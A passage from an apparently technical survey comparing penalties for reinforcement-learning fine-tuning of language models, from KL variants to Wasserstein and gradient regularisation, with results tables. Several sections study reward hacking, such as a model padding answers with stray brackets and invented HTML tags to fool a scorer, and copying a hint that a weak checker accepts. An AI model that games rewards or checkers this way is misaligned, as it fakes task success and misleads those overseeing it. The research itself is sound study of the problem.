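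| α | Strength of the pull at u = 0.01 | BIRD pass@16 (%) | Spider pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 0.99 | 71.6 | 85.7 |

Pass@16 rises with the strength of the pull, as expected from the argument about unfinished training. At α = 0.2, replay did no better on Spider than GRPO without a penalty. So the choice of divergence seems to matter when training replays reference samples, although a larger penalty weight might make up for a weaker pull. With Jensen-Shannon, increasing the weight from 0.01 to 0.2 raised Spider pass@16 from 80.8% to 84.1%.

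More replay also preserved more diversity. When the Jensen-Shannon version used every training prompt for both reward and replay, its pass@16 reached 76.6% on BIRD and 90.3% on Spider. But its accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4% on BIRD, below that of plain GRPO.

### Restricting the penalty to correct answers

Replaying only correct answers suggests a more selective penalty. Write π⁺ for a policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled to sum to 1, and π⁻ for the same policy restricted to wrong answers. Forward KL then splits into three parts:

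KL(π_ref ‖ π) = KL(accuracy of π_ref ‖ accuracy of π) + q · KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺) + (1 − q) · KL(π_ref⁻ ‖ π⁻)

The divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) between the reference policy and the trained policy can be split into three parts, which compare their accuracy, their distributions over correct answers, and their distributions over wrong answers. Penalising the first part pulls the trained policy's accuracy back towards the reference policy's. Penalising the third preserves the mix of wrong answers, which isn't useful. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proposes correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), which penalises only the second part, KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺).

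When rewards are 0 or 1, the optimum under CoKL at every β is Dymetman's filtered model, which is always correct and keeps the reference policy's odds among correct answers. CoKL therefore removes the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't favour rare correct answers any more than an f-divergence does. Its gradient raises the probability of the reference policy's correct answers and lowers that of the current policy's correct answers, which moves the odds among correct answers towards those of the reference policy.

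The researchers first tested CoKL on an artificial task with a finite set of actions, several of them correct for each input. They trained a small network with no penalty and with each of five penalties: an entropy bonus, forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and CoKL. For each method, they chose the penalty weight that brought accuracy closest to 96%. At that accuracy, CoKL covered more of the correct actions in 64 draws than the other methods and stayed much closer to the reference policy's distribution over correct actions.

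In theory, forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and CoKL all give the same distribution over correct actions at the optimum, so they should have preserved the same amount of variety. The experiment used exact rewards and penalties, which rules out sampling noise. The remaining explanations are unfinished training or the limits of a network that shares its weights across inputs. This is the clearest evidence that penalties with the same theoretical optimum can preserve different amounts of variety in practice.

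In the language-model experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, then on general chat, and measured how much mathematical accuracy the models kept rather than how diverse their outputs were. A score of 100 means that the model kept all of its accuracy, and 0 means that it lost as much as a model trained on chat with no penalty.

| Model size | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
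|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68.4 | 70.9 | 72.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 26.4 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| 4 billion | −340.1 | 45.3 | 45.8 |

Forward KL preserved far more than reverse KL in the two larger models. CoKL added little on this measure, though it usually scored higher on chat. The samples from the reference policy were essential. When the researchers removed CoKL's term for those samples in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the mathematics score fell to 3.9. The score was still 73.3 when they removed only the term for the policy's own correct answers.

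### A result in favour of reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* comes to the opposite conclusion about forward KL. The paper compares forward and reverse KL, using k3 estimators, by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Because k3 is never negative and so always pushes in the same direction, the paper also tests subtracting a baseline, the average penalty per token times the number of tokens left. The table shows pass@16 in per cent.

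| Test set | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL with baseline | Forward KL with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.2 | 22.3 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 10.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| MinervaMath | 48.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Without the baseline, reverse KL scores higher than forward KL on five of the six test sets, by 4.6 points on average. The paper suggests that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. With the baseline, the average lead shrinks to 1.5 points and forward KL scores clearly higher on MATH500. The baseline is meant only to centre the penalty, but adding it changed the reverse-KL score on MATH500 by more than 16 points, so the ranking may not be robust.

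These runs also probably did not follow the gradients of the two divergences. The paper's k3 variant sums the estimates for the current and later tokens and puts the total in the advantage, which has the same effect as putting k3 in the reward and so gives the wrong gradient for reverse KL. The forward k1 estimator has a worse problem because its formula, −log u, averages to forward KL over reference samples but to *minus* the reverse KL over policy samples. Penalising it on policy samples would reward moving away from the reference policy, which may explain why the paper reports an especially large gap between k1 and k3 with forward KL.

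These studies most likely disagree because their samples come from different sources. DPH-RL and CoKL train on stored answers from the reference policy, so the training data still includes answers that the current policy no longer produces. The future-KL algorithm samples only from the current policy. Forward KL loses its main practical advantage when estimated this way, and the estimate becomes noisier.

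The studies also measure different things. Forward KL did best in tests of forgetting, which used tasks other than the training task. The future-KL study trained and tested on mathematics. DPH-RL also trained and tested on the same task in its BIRD experiment, where forward and reverse KL were level at pass@16. A fairer test would try both divergences with both sources of samples, on the same prompts, and compare them at equal accuracy.

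### When one strategy earns much more

Forward KL can't prevent collapse if one approach has a large enough advantage in reward. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) groups answers into strategies, which are sets of answers whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together during training updates. On competition mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognisable solution methods. The paper treats training as a choice among strategies with fixed rewards and proves that, with a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, the best strategy takes nearly all the probability once its lead in reward, divided by β, passes some threshold.

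Under forward KL, the optimal policy multiplies each strategy's reference probability by β/(λ − r), where r is the strategy's reward and λ is above the highest reward. If every other strategy earns at least Δ less than the best one, this factor is below β/Δ for each of them, so their total probability is also below β/Δ. The policy therefore concentrates on the best strategy when Δ is much larger than β. Suppose the best strategy has a reference probability of 0.2 and the others are tied. Its probability reaches 99% when its lead is 6β under reverse KL, 80β under forward KL and 4.2β under Jensen-Shannon. With β = 0.01, a lead of 0.8 is enough even under forward KL.

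This theorem is compatible with the result for equal rewards because the theorem treats each strategy as a single action. Suppose that a strategy's reward is its success rate, and that the policy can't predict which attempts will succeed. It can then earn more only by choosing the more reliable strategy more often. A policy that could pick out the correct answers within each strategy would gain much less by abandoning the less reliable strategies.

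In experiments with Qwen and Phi models, GRPO suddenly lost accuracy late in training with either a KL or a Jensen-Shannon penalty, as did three training methods without such a penalty. Huang, Xu and Li instead prompt the model to try several approaches to each problem during training and add a term that balances progress among those approaches. They report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines.

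### Matching rewards within a group of samples

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which is also motivated by forward KL, but its target doesn't contain the reference policy. For each prompt, DMPO samples a group of answers from the current policy and gives answer i a target share proportional to exp(r_i/α), where α is a temperature. It compares these targets with the policy's own shares, calculated from each answer's average log-probability per token, and adds the average squared difference to the GRPO loss as an extra term. Li, Li and colleagues use squared error rather than forward KL to keep training stable.

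DMPO gives two answers with equal rewards equal target shares, whatever their reference probabilities. It can therefore favour the rarer of two correct answers, which no f-divergence from the reference policy does. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens weakens this effect. Suppose two correct answers of 100 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.10 and −0.12. The first is 7.4 times as likely as the second, but DMPO calculates shares of 50.5% and 49.5%, so the loss treats them as almost balanced.

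The target also doesn't protect against a faulty reward. If an answer that exploits the checker appears in the group, its share of the target depends only on its score, no matter how rare it is under the reference policy. DMPO relies on the ordinary KL penalty it keeps from GRPO for that protection.

The main tests used hard combinatorial problems, such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% against 38.4% when the problems were given as images. The higher scores suggest that the model explored more, but they don't measure how many different good solutions it can still produce. Like any method that samples only from the current policy, DMPO also misses answers that the policy doesn't produce, since an answer that never appears in a group gets no target share.

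## Penalties outside the f-divergence family, and limits common to all

An f-divergence compares two policies through the ratio of the probabilities they give each response, so it doesn't account for what the responses mean. Suppose the reference policy always labels a photo "cat". One trained policy switches to "kitten" half the time, and another switches to "table" half the time. Every f-divergence from the reference is the same for both policies, and reverse KL is infinite for both, even though the first policy's answers have barely changed in meaning.

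### Wasserstein penalties

A Wasserstein distance starts from a cost c(i, j) for moving probability from response j to response i. A transport plan P lists how much probability moves between each pair, and the distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan that turns one policy into the other:

W(π, π_ref) = min_P Σ P_ij · c(i, j)

If "cat" is 0.2 from "kitten" and 1 from "table", the two policies above have distances of 0.1 and 0.5. If any two different outputs are 1 apart, W is the total variation.

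This penalty accounts for how similar responses are, but not for how rare they are under the reference policy. With a penalty of β · W, the optimal policy moves response j's reference probability to whichever response i has the highest r(i) − β · c(i, j), which doesn't depend on i's reference probability. In the three-response example, let A and B be 1 apart. If C is garbled text at a distance of 10 from A and 9 from B, then for any β between 0.22 and 1 the policy moves all of A's probability to B rather than C, giving a true reward of 0.998. But if C is A with a few stray brackets, at a distance of 0.1, the policy moves A's probability to C at every β below 30, even if the reference policy almost never gives C.

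Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply the distance to each next-token distribution. Their cost is the Euclidean distance between two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the reference model. Finding the cheapest plan exactly is too slow, since a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs. They use the Sinkhorn distance instead, which subtracts the plan's entropy, divided by a constant λ, from its cost. The best plan then has a simple form:

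P_ij = a_i · exp(−λ c(i, j)) · b_j

The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds the multipliers a and b by alternately rescaling the rows of P to match the policy and the columns to match the reference policy.

The row multipliers a_i give each token i a penalty φ_i = (1/λ) log a_i. (The paper prints this formula with a minus sign, but its dual problem gives a plus.) φ_i is the rate at which the distance grows as token i gains probability, so the training code subtracts βφ_i from the reward when token i is sampled, where KL training subtracts β log u. This gives the right gradient for the choice of the current token, but only an approximate one for earlier tokens. Their updates should count the full distance at later positions, and the φ values determine that distance only up to an amount that can vary with the prefix.

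Two shortcuts keep the computation small. The method keeps each token's costs only to its 512 nearest neighbours. It also keeps only the 128 most likely tokens and the sampled token in each distribution, and pools the rest. With these shortcuts, each training step takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts and to answer Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, tuning β separately for each penalty. They had GPT-4 compare the outputs on 50 prompts and repeated the comparison five times. The table shows win rates in per cent.

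| Penalty | Summaries, against the supervised model | Summaries, against reverse KL | Dialogue, against the supervised model | Dialogue, against reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | n/a | 82.8 | n/a |
| Forward KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
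| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

The Wasserstein penalty came first on both tasks. The very low scores for forward KL and total variation probably reflect PPO's difficulty in estimating these divergences more than the penalties themselves. The comparison with reverse KL is fairer, and Wasserstein's lead over it shrank with a larger model. Gemma-7B with the Wasserstein penalty won 53.2% of comparisons with its KL counterpart, and if that figure also comes from 250 comparisons, its standard error is about 3 points. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8% of programming problems at the first attempt with Wasserstein and 8.3% with KL.

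It is also uncertain whether similarity of meaning explains the gains. The two penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training, and the Wasserstein penalty was usually milder after rescaling. Running the Sinkhorn algorithm for 30 rounds instead of 10 should bring the computed distance closer to the true one, yet the win rate against KL fell from 60.8% to 53.6%. With five rounds it was 32.8%. The Wasserstein penalty tracked the similarity of whole responses better than KL did, but still only weakly, with correlations of 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL.

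Token similarity is a rough guide to meaning. "Safe" and "unsafe" may have similar embeddings, yet replacing one with the other can reverse the advice. The trained model's ten most likely next tokens were also closer together in embedding space than under KL. Na and colleagues interpret this as coherence, but it could equally mean less variety, and they did not measure the diversity of whole responses.

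### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the distance from the reference policy altogether. If θ stands for the network's weights and J(θ) for the expected proxy reward, training maximises

J(θ) − γ · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

The second term is the squared length of the reward gradient, so training favours policies whose proxy reward changes little under small changes to the weights.

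The reasoning connects flat maxima with accurate rewards. At a flat maximum, small changes to the weights barely affect the proxy reward, and under some smoothness assumptions small changes to a response barely affect it either. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward also changes slowly between similar responses. If the proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, it must then be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose that a share ρ of the policy's response pairs are close together but have proxy scores more than K apart, while their true rewards differ by at most m. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

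2 · (σ(K) − σ(m))² · ρ

With K = 3, m = 0.5 and ρ = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. The proof that flat maxima have few such pairs covers policies that choose continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but text is discrete, and there is no agreed measure of the distance between two responses.

The penalty changes where training goes more than it changes which policy is best. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers C has the highest proxy reward and, if each response has its own adjustable score, a gradient of zero, so it remains the optimum at every γ. But the penalty can stop training from reaching it. Moving probability from A to B raises the regularised objective all the way if γ is below 2.6, while moving it from B to C does so only if γ is below 1.3, because the reward gap between B and C is larger and makes the slope steeper. At γ = 2, a policy that had reached B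 would stall at about 92% B and 8% C, with a true reward of 0.84.

To apply the penalty, the training code computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so no extra text is generated. In one set of mathematics runs, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so a step took only about 1% longer.

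Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the trained model's response to a fixed reference response.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
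|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Each method's strength was tuned separately at each model size. Gradient regularisation scored highest at every size, but at the two smaller sizes it beat the next best method by less than 2 points. Only the 1.5-billion column covers more than one run of the whole pipeline. Its three runs used reward models of different accuracy, and with the most accurate one, resets scored slightly higher than gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation had its clearest advantage with the weaker reward models, which gave the policy more to exploit.

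In theory, resets lead to the same optimum as a smaller β. Yet when Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, no fixed β matched the gold score that resets achieved, so the difference must come from the path of training. They attribute this to flatness, because the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss all fell together late in each round. That is a correlation within one training run, and other changes during a round could produce it. Resets made no real difference for Qwen 1.5B on the same task (82.0% with resets, 82.5% with ordinary KL).

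Gradient regularisation gave its largest gains when the reward was easy to exploit. The researchers trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small language model scoring the answers. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to raise its score by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, accuracy was 72.9% without a penalty, 72.4% with a KL penalty and 75.7% with gradient regularisation.

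Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy might have maxima that are flat but wrong. Gradient regularisation could then lead the policy towards them, and anyone who took a small gradient as a sign that nothing was wrong would be misled.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Restricting how far or how sharply a policy moves doesn't correct the proxy. In the earlier example of two correct answers, training to 90% accuracy raised the rarer one from 1% to 8.2% under each of the four f-divergences compared. If the rarer answer were wrong but the checker accepted it by mistake, the samples, rewards and gradients would be the same, so training would produce the same policy and make the wrong answer about eight times as common.

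Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, turn this into a general result. They consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, and they give the developers a complete record of training, with every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient. Take any way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong, and swap the two groups. The checker's verdicts are unchanged, so the record is too. Three limits follow for any method that uses only the record:

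- It can't detect whether the checker makes such errors, because it raises an alarm equally often whether they exist or not.
- For any accepted answer, its verdict is wrong at least half the time under one of the two divisions.
- It can't guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer, because an update that does so under one division does the opposite under the other.

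Moya and colleagues apply the third limit to the KL penalty, to gradient regularisation and to a penalty that restores the reference policy's ratio between two accepted responses. The same argument covers chi-squared and Wasserstein penalties, because the code computes them from the policy, the reference policy and fixed costs, and none of these depends on which accepted responses are right.

The KL penalty does limit how much accepted errors can increase. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence can't exceed the gain in acceptance divided by β, and the probability of accepted errors can't change by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. If acceptance starts at 50% and β is 10, errors can rise by at most 16 percentage points. At β = 0.1, the KL limit is 5 nats, and the resulting bound on errors is above 100 percentage points,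 so it rules nothing out.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible pattern of errors, but a penalty can still work on a particular task, where outside knowledge may rule some patterns out. Each penalty in effect relies on an assumption about the errors. KL and chi-squared help when the errors lie among responses that the reference policy rarely gives, a Wasserstein penalty helps when they lie far from ordinary text, and gradient regularisation helps when they form sharp peaks in the proxy reward. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues where the errors did not form such peaks, gradient regularisation let the probability of accepted errors rise.

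They also built a language-model task in which the assumption fails badly. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the others wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

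Auditing accepted answers to check whether they were correct fixed this. A corrective update lowers the probability of the errors found, after the part of the update that would slow the growth in acceptance is removed. Accuracy reached 97.2% with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a quarter audited. The formal guarantee requires the audits to cover every error the policy produces. Partial auditing probably worked here because nearly all the errors were of one kind, so correcting some also suppressed the rest.

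### Working on the reward instead

The robust-regret method of Wang and colleagues (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, not the team behind f-DPO) starts from regret, the gap between a policy's average reward and the best that any policy could earn from the same rewards. The method looks for the policy with the smallest regret when an opponent may change the rewards for a prompt by a total of δ. The opponent does most harm by raising a single response k, which lets the best policy earn r_k + δ but gives π only δ · π_k more than before. The worst-case regret is therefore

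δ + max_k (r_k − δ · π_k) − E_π[r]

The largest threats are responses that have a high proxy reward but that the policy rarely gives, so the best policy spreads its probability over several high-scoring responses.

Ordinary robust optimisation would maximise the worst-case reward instead. Wang and colleagues prove that minimising regret gives at least as high a true reward as this when the proxy ranks the responses correctly. In the three-response example, the proxy ranks them incorrectly. With δ = 4, the size of the proxy's error on C, the regret-minimising policy answers C 75% of the time and B 25%, for a true reward of −0.50. A larger δ brings the policy closer to equal probabilities, but the true reward stays below zero, compared with 0.098 for the reference policy. The formula contains no reference probabilities, so C's low probability under the reference policy gives no protection.

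The practical algorithm stays closer to the reference policy because it starts there and learns only from responses it samples. It adds a bonus to the reward of high-scoring responses that risk being neglected, and it raises δ as the measured KL grows. Wang and colleagues set the initial δ by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model on a few prompts, so the method uses some information about the proxy's errors.

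When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on Anthropic's prompts, robust regret reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, GRPO 1.27, PPO 1.20 and ordinary robust optimisation 0.79, averaged over five seeds. A developer could find these peaks only with the gold model, and the comparison has no separate row for a KL penalty.

The same test included reward-model ensembles, in which developers train several reward models and average their scores, with or without subtracting a penalty for disagreement. The versions without and with the penalty reached 0.94 and 1.00, both below plain PPO. One small experiment doesn't settle how useful ensembles are, and Moya and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Disagreement exposes an error only if the models make different mistakes. If they all extrapolate a high score for Response C, their average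 is as wrong as a single model's score.

Fresh preference data adds judgements of the responses that the policy now gives, which the other methods lack. At the β = 0.5 optimum, labellers would see Response C in about 36 of every 100 pairs, instead of 2 in every 1,000. Collecting new comparisons takes time and money, which is why developers turn to penalties. The new comparisons also help only with errors that labellers can recognise and that the policy already makes often enough to appear in the sample.
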